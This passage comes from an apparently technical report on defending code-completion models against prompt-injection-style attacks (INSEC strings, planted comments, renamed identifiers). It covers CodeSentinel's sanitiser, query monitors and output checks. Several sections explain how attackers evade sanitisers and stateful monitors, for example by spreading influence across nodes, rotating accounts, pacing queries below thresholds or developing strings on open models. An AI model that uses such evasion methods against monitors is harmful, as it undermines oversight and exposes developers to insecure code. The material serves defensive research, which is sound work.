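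Suppose a comment has twelve tokens, of which seven have a loss of 2 and five have a loss of 10. The average over the whole comment is 5.3. With a starting fraction of 40%, the entropy term reduces the fraction to about 36%, which rounds up to five tokens. The five tokens with the highest loss average 10, so the seven ordinary tokens no longer mask the suspect string by lowering the average.

CodeSentinel then compares this average with clean nodes of the same type, because names, strings and comments differ in how predictable they normally are. For any signal $h$, the calibrated value is

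$$Z_h(n) = \frac{h(n) - \mu_h}{\sigma_h},$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of that signal in the clean nodes. If the corresponding average for clean comments were 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the comment above would score 4, meaning four standard deviations above normal.

Two more signals help detect a short string inside a long comment: the highest average loss in any small window and the largest jump in loss between neighbouring tokens. The layer's final score is the higher of the calibrated top-loss average and a weighted mix of these two signals.

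### The influence test

Nodes containing natural-looking text can pass both layers. To test these nodes, CodeSentinel measures how much replacing a node with something neutral changes the surrogate model's prediction. Each replacement requires another run of the surrogate, so CodeSentinel tests a limited number of nodes per prompt. It chooses those whose tokens become much more or much less predictable when the surrogate also has the surrounding code.

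Let $P$ be the surrogate's probabilities for the next token with the node in place, and $Q$ the probabilities after neutralising it. The influence score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions:

$$s_3(n) = \frac12\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac12\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)},\qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

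To apply this to the ticket example, suppose the developer has already typed the query as far as `WHERE id =`. A question mark would begin the secure version, and a quotation mark would begin the insecure one. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

| Next token | With the planted comment ($P$) | After neutralising it ($Q$) | Average ($M$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 20% | 70% | 45% |
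| Quotation mark | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first sum is $0.2\log_2(0.2/0.45) + 0.7\log_2(0.7/0.45)$, or about 0.21. The last row adds nothing, because its probability does not change. The second sum has the same value, so the influence score is 0.21. If this exceeds the threshold, CodeSentinel empties the comment. Neutralising the developer's note about closed tickets would hardly change the prediction at this point, so that note would stay.

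The result depends heavily on where the cursor is, because for completion tasks Cheng and colleagues compare predictions only for the next token. In the original ticket example, the cursor comes right after `res =`, and both versions of the query continue with `cur.exec("SELECT`. The planted comment would barely affect that first token, so the influence test would probably miss it. Having the surrogate generate the whole line with and without each node would reveal the difference but take much longer.

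The problem does not arise when a model reviews code, because the first word of its answer can be the verdict, such as "vulnerable" or "safe". Two of the six attack families in CodeSentinel's evaluation, Flashboom and CoTDeceptor, target code reviewers. The reported averages include these two, so they give only a rough idea of how well the influence test works on completions.

### Detection results

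Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on matched harmless and attacked samples from the six families. They chose all thresholds on a separate validation set, then measured the F1 score for individual nodes. The ITGen attack substitutes misleading identifiers.

| Attack | CodeSentinel | CodeGarrison | DePA | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEC | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| ShadowCode | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
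| XOXO | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Flashboom | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| ITGen | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| CoTDeceptor | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

CodeSentinel did best against INSEC and ShadowCode, whose optimised strings the token-loss layer should catch. Its score of 0.80 on XOXO is more interesting because XOXO's renamed variables are natural text. The influence test was the strongest single layer and the slowest. Adding the layers one after another raised recall while precision stayed about the same.

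The comparison somewhat favours CodeSentinel, because the other three systems were designed to find poisoned training data. CodeGarrison also classifies a whole code sample without locating the suspicious part, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they turned its classifications into scores for single nodes.

CodeGarrison, the closest competitor, works quite differently. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) trained a neural network to recognise poisoned code from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent code. They used 250,000 Java samples, half of them altered by one of four attacks. On test samples from the same attacks, CodeGarrison was right 94% of the time.

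In a harder test, the classifier had to detect an attack missing from its training data. Accuracy remained between 92.5% and 95.1% for three of the attacks but fell sharply for CodeFooler, which replaces names with similar ones. Ghannoum and Ghafari give this result as 60.9% in a table and 68.6% in part of the text. Only the lower figure fits their reported average of 85.6%. Half of the test samples were clean, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. They explain that CodeFooler's changes hardly alter the embeddings, so the classifier has very little to detect.

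CodeSentinel's rules and scores should depend less on examples of a particular attack. To check this, Cheng and colleagues left out one attack family at a time when choosing the thresholds, then tested on that family. The average F1 fell only from 0.80 to 0.763. The scores for INSEC, ShadowCode and CoTDeceptor did not change, and Flashboom's rose from 0.79 to 0.865. The scores for XOXO and ITGen, which use natural-looking names, fell from 0.80 to 0.673 and from 0.77 to 0.630 respectively. CodeSentinel is therefore least dependable against new attacks of this kind, which simpler filters cannot catch.

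This test changed only the thresholds, and the designers already knew all six families when they chose the rules and candidate types. None of the six families uses plain English instructions like those Munir and colleagues placed in comments. Such instructions can pass the first two layers, so detecting them would depend mostly on the influence test.

### Fewer successful attacks, and what this costs

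Detection helps only if removing the flagged nodes stops the attack. Cheng and colleagues sent the cleaned code to three commercial models, with a local surrogate doing all the scoring:

| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 8.3% |

CodeSentinel reduced the attacks' success rate by about two thirds or slightly more on each of the three models it protected. This is good evidence that a small surrogate can protect a model whose probabilities the defender cannot obtain. The surrogates had at most a few billion parameters, and detection was similar across them. However, the results do not separate attacks on code completion from attacks on code review, so the benefit for a completion engine could be larger or smaller. The three protected models are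 also among the smaller, cheaper ones their makers sell.

By default, CodeSentinel edits only the copy of the code that it sends to the model, not the developer's files. For languages in which it can make safer edits, it offers a stricter mode that renames an identifier everywhere in its scope, replaces strings only with strings of a compatible type, and removes a disconnected block only if analysis shows that the program can never reach it. In this mode, it then parses the result again and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax.

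The share of harmless tasks solved at the first attempt still fell by 6.2 percentage points, to 89.9%, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. This is a pass ratio of about 93.5%, somewhat higher than the 89.6% that Jenko and colleagues measured after deleting every comment. The difference is only suggestive, because the two tests used different exercises and Cheng and colleagues do not name the model behind the MBPP figure.

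The result on RepoBench, which tests completion within larger projects, looks much worse. Exact match fell by 32.7 points to 67.3%, which implies that it was 100% before cleaning. No completion engine reproduces the original next line every time, so the measure probably compares the text with and without CodeSentinel. If so, CodeSentinel changed about a third of the harmless samples. BLEU-4, which measures overlapping word sequences, stayed at 94%, so the changes were mostly small. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall in exact match to changes in the code's wording.

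Small changes can still matter to a developer. If CodeSentinel renames a function in the model's copy, the engine may suggest a call to the new name, which does not exist in the project.

### Attackers who know about CodeSentinel

Cheng and colleagues first tried attacks optimised to avoid DePA. DePA's F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.23, and CodeSentinel's fell from 0.81 to 0.72. CodeSentinel therefore does not rely on improbable text alone, but these attacks were not optimised to avoid CodeSentinel.

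The researchers then tested three attacks designed for CodeSentinel itself, each probing a different assumption of the influence test:

| Assumption under test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless nodes will not use up the limited number of tests | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Neutralising one node reveals the attack's full influence | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The malicious node will stand out enough for CodeSentinel to test it | 0.82 | 0.66 |

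These scores are labelled AUROC in the table's title but F1 in the text. The title is more likely to be right, because the starting value of 0.82 matches the AUROC that Cheng and colleagues report elsewhere, whereas their overall F1 is 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious node scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

How serious the results are depends on whether 0.62 is an F1 score or an AUROC. Cheng and colleagues conclude that CodeSentinel gets worse under pressure but does not collapse. An F1 of 0.62 would fit that conclusion, because the detector would still find many malicious nodes without too many false alarms. An AUROC of 0.62 would mean that CodeSentinel ranks malicious nodes above benign ones only slightly more often than chance.

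The largest drop came when the attacker spread the influence over several places, so that neutralising one of them changed little. In principle, a defender should test groups of nodes together. Cheng and colleagues describe this ideal as finding the set $S$ that maximises

$$d\big(P, Q_S\big) - \lambda\, U(S),$$

where $Q_S$ is the prediction after neutralising every node in $S$, $d$ is the distance between the predictions, and $\lambda U(S)$ is a penalty for damaging the code. But with 40 candidates there are 10,700 possible groups of up to three nodes, far too many to test while someone is typing. CodeSentinel could group nodes with identical or similar text and neutralise each group at once. This would help against repetition, though an attacker could respond by varying the wording.

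The three tests cover only the influence layer, and each attacker used one technique at a time. An attacker who combined techniques could do better. No one outside the team that designed CodeSentinel appears to have replicated its results.

### Why influence is not malice

Even a more accurate influence test would have trouble separating malicious comments from useful ones, because both change predictions. Since the model has no information about who wrote an instruction, a developer's instruction and an attacker's should have similar influence scores.

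Suppose a project's older queries all use string formatting, and a security engineer adds a comment to a shared file saying that new queries must use placeholders. Without the comment, the surrogate gives the question mark a probability of 20% and the quotation mark 70%. With the comment, the probabilities are reversed. This is the earlier example in reverse, and the influence score is again 0.21 because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric. A threshold that removes the planted comment would also remove the engineer's comment, and the engine would go back to writing insecure queries.

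Cheng and colleagues' definition of an attack includes the direction of the change in the model's output, which is harmful with the malicious nodes in place and safe once the defender neutralises them. The influence score measures only the size of the change, because the sanitiser cannot identify which output is harmful. A service could add this information by generating completions with and without the node and checking both for weaknesses. It would then remove the node only if the completion became safer. This would need two completions for every suspicious node, and it could work only for weaknesses that the checker recognises.

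Knowing where a comment came from would also help. A service could apply a low threshold to newly downloaded libraries and a high one to files the team has reviewed. The engineer's warning would then probably survive, but useful comments in new libraries would remain at risk.

### Other criteria for removing text

Other recent sanitisers use different evidence to select what to remove. Most were designed for agents and chat assistants, which receive an explicit task from the user.

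*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and no model, so it should add little delay. It removes text that imitates a system or user message, and tool output that addresses the agent about its task. Looking for these signs helps against attempts to take over an agent, but a planted comment can avoid both by simply describing how the project builds its queries.

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes sentences that are incompatible with the user's instruction, along with neighbouring sentences that belong to the same injected passage. This would work well if a user asked for a summary of a document that contained an order to send an email. In code completion, the implied instruction is to continue the code, and a comment recommending string formatting is compatible with that instruction.

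*AgentSentry* (2026) is closer to the influence test. It reruns an agent with controlled changes at the points where a tool returns text, finds where the agent departed from its task, and cleans the context from there. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, no attack succeeded, and the agents still completed 74.55% of their tasks while under attack. A defender can compare an agent's behaviour with its task, but a completion engine often has no stated task beyond the unfinished code. Repeated runs would also be too slow for most inline suggestions.

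A provider that runs its own model could use the model's internal signals instead. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows how to detect injected text token by token from the model's attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others. This could locate a planted instruction more precisely than a score for a whole node. But a developer's comment should also attract attention when the engine follows it, so a detector for code would need training examples of both useful and malicious comments.

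A sanitiser can also check whether a comment is true. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested this in *ALIBI* for models that review code. They used a separate language model to remove every comment it could not verify from the code itself. Fewer than 3% of the misleading comments got through, but the attackers had not adapted them to this defence.

Verification works better for review than for completion, because a reviewer can compare the comments with finished code. In the ticket example, a planted comment saying that the project uses string formatting would pass, since `find_report` does that. The developer's note that the function should return `None` for a closed ticket would fail, because nobody has yet written the code that would confirm it.

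## Monitoring queries for signs of an attack

A filter that inspects one prompt at a time has little evidence of an attack when a planted comment reads naturally and describes the project correctly. But an attack often involves many requests, which together can form a pattern that no single request shows. Query monitoring looks for the repeated queries an attacker makes from their account while developing an attack string, and for a finished string that recurs across requests from a victim's account.

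Jenko and colleagues suggest that providers defend against INSEC by interrupting repeated queries that serve to optimise an attack, and by alerting users when a string recurs unusually often. They tested neither proposal. Most of the evidence on the first proposal comes from image classifiers, where researchers have worked on the same problem since at least 2019.

### The traffic that INSEC's search produces

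INSEC's search tests many strings on the same few pieces of code. It keeps a pool of 20 candidate strings, and in each round it adds a randomly altered copy of every candidate, which makes up to 40. It then scores each string by having the engine complete four training tasks 16 times. A round therefore takes at most

$$40 \times 4 \times 16 = 2{,}560$$

completions. The 20 best strings go into the next round. After the last round, the search tries the remaining candidates on four new tasks and keeps the winner.

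A full run against GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct for one type of weakness used at most 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens. Jenko and colleagues do not give the number of requests, but it can be estimated from these totals. If every request had returned a single completion, the average prompt would have been only 1.6 times as long as the completion, which is too short for tasks that average 9 to 34 lines of code, depending on the weakness. The search probably requested all 16 completions of a prompt at once, so a round took 160 requests. If prompts averaged 300 tokens, the run took about 7,000 requests.

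This volume is not suspicious, since a developer whose editor sends 500 requests a day reaches 7,000 in two weeks. A simple cap on requests would therefore either miss the attacker or obstruct ordinary customers. The content of the requests is much more unusual, because in each round the same four pieces of code arrive 40 times each, identical except for about five tokens above the cursor.

A provider could also monitor the completions for vulnerabilities. The search keeps the strings that produce the most vulnerable code, so the vulnerability rate on those four tasks should climb from round to round. CodeQL was too slow for Jenko and colleagues to run during the search, so they used simple hand-written rules instead. A provider could write similar rules, but it would need them for many weaknesses, while the attacker needs them for only one.

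### How a monitor works

Researchers call this kind of monitor a stateful defence, because it keeps a memory of earlier queries. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the parts that such defences have in common. In a completion service, they would work together as follows:

1. The service reduces each request to a short fingerprint.
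2. It stores the fingerprint with the account and the time.
3. It compares the new fingerprint with earlier ones from the same account, for example over the past 24 hours.
4. It checks whether the number of near-identical requests exceeds a threshold.
5. If so, it slows the account down, refuses further requests, blocks the account or asks a person to review the traffic.

According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), these defences differ mainly in how they compute the fingerprint. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), for example, was developed for images, but it adapts a technique already used to find plagiarised source code and spam, so it is easy to translate back to text.

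The monitor would compute a cryptographic hash of every run of 20 consecutive tokens in a completion request, together with a secret value, and keep the 50 largest hashes as the request's fingerprint. An attacker who knows the method but not the secret value cannot predict which parts of the request end up in the fingerprint.

A prompt of 400 tokens contains 381 runs of 20 consecutive tokens. Replacing a five-token comment changes 24 of them and leaves 357 unchanged, so the old and new fingerprints would share about 46 of their 50 hashes. Two unrelated pieces of code would share almost none. Blacklight's usual setting flags a query when more than half of its hashes match an earlier query, and INSEC's trial prompts would be far above that threshold.

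This monitor can be slower than a sanitiser because it can run after the developer has received the suggestion. The attacker needs thousands of responses, so stopping him after the first few hundred would still prevent most of the search.

### Why ordinary typing looks like an attack

Blacklight assumes that harmless queries are rarely as similar to each other as attack queries are. This assumption is reasonable for photographs. Li and colleagues found that, in a large image collection, consecutive attack images were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ordinary images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that stills from a security camera are an exception, because they are nearly identical but harmless.

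Code completion is more like the security camera, because an editor sends a new request whenever the developer pauses, and most of the code is the same as a few seconds earlier. If the developer adds five tokens at the cursor in the middle of a 400-token prompt, 362 of the original 381 runs remain, and the two fingerprints again share about 46 hashes. Unmodified, Blacklight's test would flag nearly every request from an ordinary developer.

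Boilerplate causes false matches between different files. If two 400-token prompts begin with the same 200-token licence header, they have 181 runs in common, and their fingerprints would share a little under half of their hashes, which is close to the threshold even if the rest of the code is completely different. The monitor could avoid this by ignoring hashes that occur in many accounts.

Typing is harder to exclude, but as someone types, each version of the prefix contains the one before, whereas INSEC's search keeps the code the same and replaces one comment with another. A better monitor would therefore count the different comments an account has tried above otherwise identical code. It should treat a half-typed comment and its finished version as one, so that pauses in typing don't raise the count.

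In the ticket example, a developer might reword the note about closed tickets three or four times to get a better suggestion. INSEC's search would try 40 comments at the same place in a single round. A threshold of 20 comments would stop the search partway through its first round, and the developer would stay well below it.

Some legitimate customers would still exceed the limit. A company comparing completion engines, or a researcher studying how comments affect them, may well try dozens of wordings on the same function. The provider could exempt customers who announce such tests. It could also examine the completions, because trying many comments is much more unusual when the code becomes steadily less secure.

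Even a small false positive rate is a problem because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which are developing attacks, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% per account. The monitor would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If the provider blocked flagged accounts automatically, more than 99% of the blocks would be mistakes, so it would do better to slow those accounts down and have someone review them.

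### What happened with image classifiers

The attacks on image classifiers resemble INSEC's search. The attacker wants to change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. He makes small changes and uses the classifier's responses to refine them, which can take thousands of queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each account's queries. Their monitor converts every image into a short list of numbers that changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. It calculates the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones, and flags the query if this distance is too small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

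Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. If the provider closes an account after each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. Chen and colleagues considered this a real burden as long as each new account requires something like a payment card or a phone number.

Blacklight is instead designed for attackers who can easily open new accounts. It compares each query with those of all users and rejects any that match, without banning anyone. In tests by Li and colleagues, it detected most attacks after two to six queries. When it rejected the flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying.

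These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defence. Feng and colleagues tested four monitors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. Their main insight was that an attacker can learn from a rejection that two queries were too similar, and use this to keep later queries just far enough apart. For every combination of rejection-based defence and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded in 99% or more of cases. The additional queries would have cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services. Changing Blacklight's settings increased the number of queries the attacks needed but did not stop them.

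Banning accounts did not help much either. Feng and colleagues needed fewer than 25 accounts for each attack against the per-account monitor, and only two for the most efficient attack. Newer attacks use far fewer queries than those of 2019, and the monitor cannot flag an account until it has 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker would need 140 accounts to make INSEC's estimated 7,000 requests at 50 per account. This would be a nuisance for someone working alone, but probably not for a criminal group.

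A monitor for code might be even easier to avoid. The image attacks measure how the classifier responds to tiny changes, so they have to send similar queries. INSEC only needs to estimate how often a string leads to vulnerable code, which doesn't require the same four tasks in every round. An attacker who expected monitoring could vary the surrounding code so that his queries no longer looked alike, although his scores would become noisier and he would need more queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) similarly criticises pairwise comparison because attackers can adjust their queries to stay below the threshold, and because it raises false alarms when harmless queries happen to be alike.

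The provider can make it harder for an attacker to learn from rejections. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker cannot tell which query led to the ban. Li and colleagues considered returning misleading answers but decided against it because it takes more computation and might let a correct answer through.

Misleading answers may be more practical for code completion. Once the monitor flags an account, the service could ignore the comment above the cursor when it generates suggestions. All 40 candidate strings would then score about the same, so the attacker could not tell which ones to keep. A developer flagged by mistake would still get suggestions, but they would not reflect that comment. A careful attacker could detect the change by testing a harmless comment, so this defense would also only slow the attack.

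### Monitors for language models

Work on language models since 2025 has mostly addressed other kinds of misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides a test for monitors that record each user's queries and responses and block the user when evidence of misuse accumulates. It assumes that each user keeps the same account, but notes that attackers may try to evade monitoring by changing accounts.

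Other monitors depend less on individual accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a way to detect attackers who query a model to copy it. The method compares the overall distribution of a batch of recent queries with that of past benign queries. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. INSEC's search should stand out, because an hour of its traffic would contain little besides four short programs. If the batch covers the whole service, however, INSEC's few thousand requests would be too few to notice among millions.

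*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) covers the situation closest to INSEC's, because its attacker also refines a prompt over many attempts. The defence keeps learning during the attack. The model's answers stayed closer to refusals than they did with an earlier defence, under which the model gradually stopped refusing as the attack went on. A completion engine has no comparable refusal to reinforce. Each of INSEC's trial prompts is an ordinary request to finish a function, so the provider would have to recognise from the code that something is wrong.

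The most ambitious test, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), used no account information. It tried to detect people who split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts and submit them separately. One model was trained to place parts of the same harmful plan close together, even when they share little wording. A second model checks the matches so that the monitor does not flag people who merely ask about related topics. TwinGate detected more than 76% of the malicious plans with a false positive rate below 0.2%. It adds almost no delay because it runs while the main model is still reading the prompt.

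Even at that false positive rate, a developer who sends 500 code completion requests a day could get up to one false alarm daily. TwinGate also has a different task, which is to connect requests that look unrelated. INSEC's requests are obviously related, so the monitor has to distinguish them from harmless requests that resemble each other just as closely.

A later study by some of the same researchers had much less encouraging results. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring methods, including a version of TwinGate, against attackers using identities that the provider could not link. They allowed each method to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No method stopped the attacks within these limits. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of the attacks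 succeeded at the first attempt.

This result applies only partly to INSEC. In a decomposition attack, each request is one that an innocent user might also send, so only the account connects the attacker's requests. INSEC's trial prompts share the same code, which connects them even if they come from different accounts. If the attacker varied the code, the provider would lose that connection and need some of the measures that Sun, Zhao and colleagues recommend, such as linking identities better or making new ones harder to create.

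### Strings developed somewhere else

A provider can monitor only its own service, and an attacker can develop a string on an open model that he runs himself. Jenko and colleagues tested how well this works. They took strings developed on two open models and used them on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct without any further adjustment:

| Where the search ran | Vulnerability rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct |
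|---|---|
| No attack | 22% |
| StarCoder-3B | 55% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 59% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself | 73% |

The strings borrowed from an open model achieved about two thirds of the full increase in one case and nearly three quarters in the other. A perfect monitor on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct would therefore have reduced the attack's vulnerability rate by only 14 to 18 percentage points. Searching on an open model is also cheap, taking around six hours of rented computing time. ShadowCode's strings also came from an open model, and they worked on Copilot in most cases.

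Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for images. A defence that looks for a sequence of queries cannot detect attackers who prepare a picture entirely on their own model and submit only the finished version. The researchers recommended combining the monitor with a defence against such attacks.

An attacker may not need much of a search, since INSEC's starting strings and the Oxford study's plain comments worked well without one. But searching helps more for some weaknesses than for others. In a C program that reserves too little memory for a piece of text, the best starting strings led StarCoder-3B to write the vulnerable line in at most 14% of completions. After the search, the rate was 63%, and the winning string had developed from a random one that was not the best in the initial pool. If the attacker had no open model to run this search on, a monitor that interrupted it early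 would have prevented most of the harm.

It is unclear how quickly the attack weakens when the attacker can make fewer queries. Jenko and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 1 to 160 and found that a pool of about 20 worked best, but they kept the total computation the same.

### Finding a finished string in a victim's requests

Monitoring for a finished attack string does not depend on where the attacker developed it, because the monitoring checks for the string in tampered requests. INSEC's string recurs in these requests hundreds of times a day.

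Counting repetitions is not enough, because harmless text recurs just as often. The position of the string is a better sign. An ordinary comment stays where somebody wrote it, while INSEC's string is always on the line above the cursor and moves along with it. The monitor could therefore count the number of different places in the code where the same comment has appeared directly above the cursor. The figures below are invented, for a developer who sends 500 requests in a day while working in 30 places:

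| Recurring text | Requests that contain it | Places where it is directly above the cursor |
|---|---|---|
| INSEC's string | 500 | 30 |
| A licence header | 450 | 1 |
| The note about closed tickets | 40 | 1 |
| A standard comment that switches off a style warning | 120 | 4 |

With a threshold of ten places, the monitor would flag only INSEC's string, about a third of the way through the day. Until then, the developer would receive manipulated suggestions. A provider could shorten this period by comparing accounts. If the same five-token mixture of words and symbols appears above the cursor at several unrelated companies, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The provider could then remove the string from all further requests, including those of developers whose editors became infected only that morning.

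Some alarms would be false. A company might deliberately add a comment such as "This code should be secure" above the cursor in every request, which creates the same pattern as an attack. The provider could tell the two apart by asking the customer or by testing whether the comment makes completions less secure.

The response has to differ from the one for an attack in development, because blocking the account would punish the victim. The service should remove the string and warn the developer to check their installed extensions. It should send the warning by email or to the company's administrator, since a malicious extension could suppress a message inside the editor.

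Attackers can adapt to this monitor as well. They could switch between several strings, or add one only to requests that seem relevant to security. Either change would make each string less frequent but complicate the extension, and every extra string would require another search. Attackers could also have a language model write a new comment for each request, which would leave no recurring text, but the developer might notice the delay.

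Planted content is much harder to find in this way. A comment in a popular library recurs across thousands of accounts because thousands of projects use the library, and it stays in the same place in the file, like any other comment. A monitor that counts repetitions can't distinguish it from a licence header.

### Retention, privacy and shared accounts

Both kinds of monitoring require the provider to keep a record of what customers have sent, but storage is not the main obstacle. A fingerprint of 50 32-byte hashes takes 1.6 kilobytes. A million developers who each send 500 requests a day would therefore generate about 800 gigabytes daily, which a large provider could keep for weeks.

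How long a monitor keeps its query records matters because a patient attacker can wait for them to be cleared. Blacklight clears its records about once a day. If a completion service did the same and allowed 20 different comments per place each day, an attacker with four training tasks could send 80 trial prompts a day without being flagged. A run of 7,000 prompts would then take about three months, or nine days with ten accounts. Keeping records for several weeks would make the attack much slower, but the provider would also hold information about its customers' code for longer.

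Stored queries are sensitive because the code in a prompt is often confidential. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Storing hashes is safer than storing the code because nobody can read a hash directly. But someone who has both the hashes and the secret value used to compute them can still check whether a customer's code contains a particular passage. Replacing the secret value every day and deleting the old one would prevent this, but the monitor could then no longer compare today's requests with yesterday's. If a provider has promised a customer not to retain prompts at all, it can compare requests only while they are in memory.

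Shared accounts make these patterns even harder to interpret. When a team uses one account or access key, several people may be editing copies of the same file, and their requests will resemble each other even though nobody is running a search. A service that resells completions may have thousands of users behind a single key. Blocking a shared account would cut off all its users because of one person.

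Sharing an account can also hide a finished string. If one developer in a team of 50 has installed a malicious extension, the string appears in only about 2% of the account's requests. The provider should count repeated strings separately for each editor installation or login session. Its login system should issue the identifiers for these, because a malicious extension could change identifiers that the editor generates.

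## Checking the generated code

An attacker can avoid query monitoring by developing a string on another model or by planting one comment in a library. But the attack succeeds only if the engine writes insecure code, so a defender can also check the completion for weaknesses.

An output check works regardless of what caused the weakness, because an SQL injection looks much the same whether the engine followed INSEC's string, a planted comment in plain English or a misleading variable name. The check also catches the many mistakes the engine makes without an attacker. The engine keeps its full context, so completions become less useful only when the check delays them or flags harmless code. However, the check has to detect the weakness, often in unfinished code.

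### Following a ticket number into the database

A longer version of the ticket example shows how the main kinds of checker work. Here `show_ticket` handles requests from a website, and the engine has just written the last two lines:

```python
def show_ticket(request, cur):
    q_id = request.args.get("id")
    return get_ticket(cur, q_id)

def get_ticket(cur, q_id):
    # return the matching row, or None if the ticket is closed
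    query = "SELECT * FROM t WHERE id = '{}'".format(q_id)
    res = cur.exec(query)
```

A pattern rule describes what insecure code looks like. One rule might flag any call to `exec` that builds its command with `format` inside the parentheses. It would catch the one-line version that Copilot wrote under the INSEC attack, but not a version that formats the command a line earlier. A rule for `execute`, the method name in Python's standard database interface, would miss both. Other rules flag a particular value, such as `verify=False`, which turns off the certificate check on a web connection.

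Taint analysis follows the data through the program. The analyser has a list of sources, where data from outsiders enters, and a list of sinks, where such data can do harm. In the example it would proceed like this:

| Code | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `request.args.get("id")` | The program reads a value from the visitor's request | Source: `q_id` is tainted |
| `get_ticket(cur, q_id)` | The value moves into another function | `q_id` is still tainted |
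| `.format(q_id)` | The value becomes part of the SQL command | `query` is now tainted too |
| `cur.exec(query)` | The database runs the command | Sink: the analyser raises an alarm |

The analyser also has a list of steps that make data safe, such as converting the ticket number to an integer, which cannot contain SQL syntax. Let $F$ be the graph of how data moves through the program, and let $S$, $K$ and $C$ be the sources, sinks and cleaning steps. The analyser raises an alarm if

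$$\exists\, s \in S,\; k \in K:\quad s \rightsquigarrow k \ \text{ in } F \setminus C,$$

that is, if some path leads from a source to a sink without passing through a cleaning step. The secure version passes the visitor's value to `exec` as a separate argument, which the analyser does not count as a sink, so it raises no alarm.

Most analysers combine string matching, checks of constant values and data-flow analysis. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the rules for 247 vulnerabilities into these three categories.

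A model judge is a language model that reads the code and decides whether it is vulnerable. It doesn't need a separate rule for each weakness, and it can recognise `exec` as a database call from the surrounding code. *CoTDeceptor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which language models reached an F1 score of 0.797 and conventional static analysis reached 0.546. But it also cites JITVUL, a test that gives models both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function. The models called most samples vulnerable, including the repaired ones. If half of the samples are vulnerable, a judge that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.67, so a fairly high score does not show that a judge can recognise safe code.

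### Checking unfinished code

All of these methods work better on a finished program than on a completion. When the engine suggests the query, `show_ticket` may be in a file that the checker does not receive, or the developer may not have written it yet. Taint analysis then finds a sink but no source. The checker could assume that outsiders control every function argument, but it would flag many internal functions that only receive safe values. If it counts only known sources, it misses the injection.

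A half-written file may not parse. Bandit, a widely used analyser for Python, relies on Python's own parser, which rejects the whole file if one bracket is missing. A checker could use a more tolerant parser such as Tree-sitter, or analyse only the function around the cursor. Many analysers for compiled languages such as C work best on a program that builds, and an unfinished one usually does not.

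The checker also has to separate new weaknesses from old ones. A colleague's `find_report` already contains an SQL injection, and if the checker blocked every suggestion in that file because of it, the engine would be useless there. Let $A(x)$ be the set of weaknesses that the checker finds in program $x$. With prefix $p$, completion $c$ and suffix $s$, the new weaknesses are

$$N(c) = A(p + c + s) \setminus A(p + s).$$

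Checking $c$ alone can miss a path from source to sink that spans two completions. A developer might first accept the line that builds `query` and later the line that runs it. The second line looks harmless by itself, but it completes the path.

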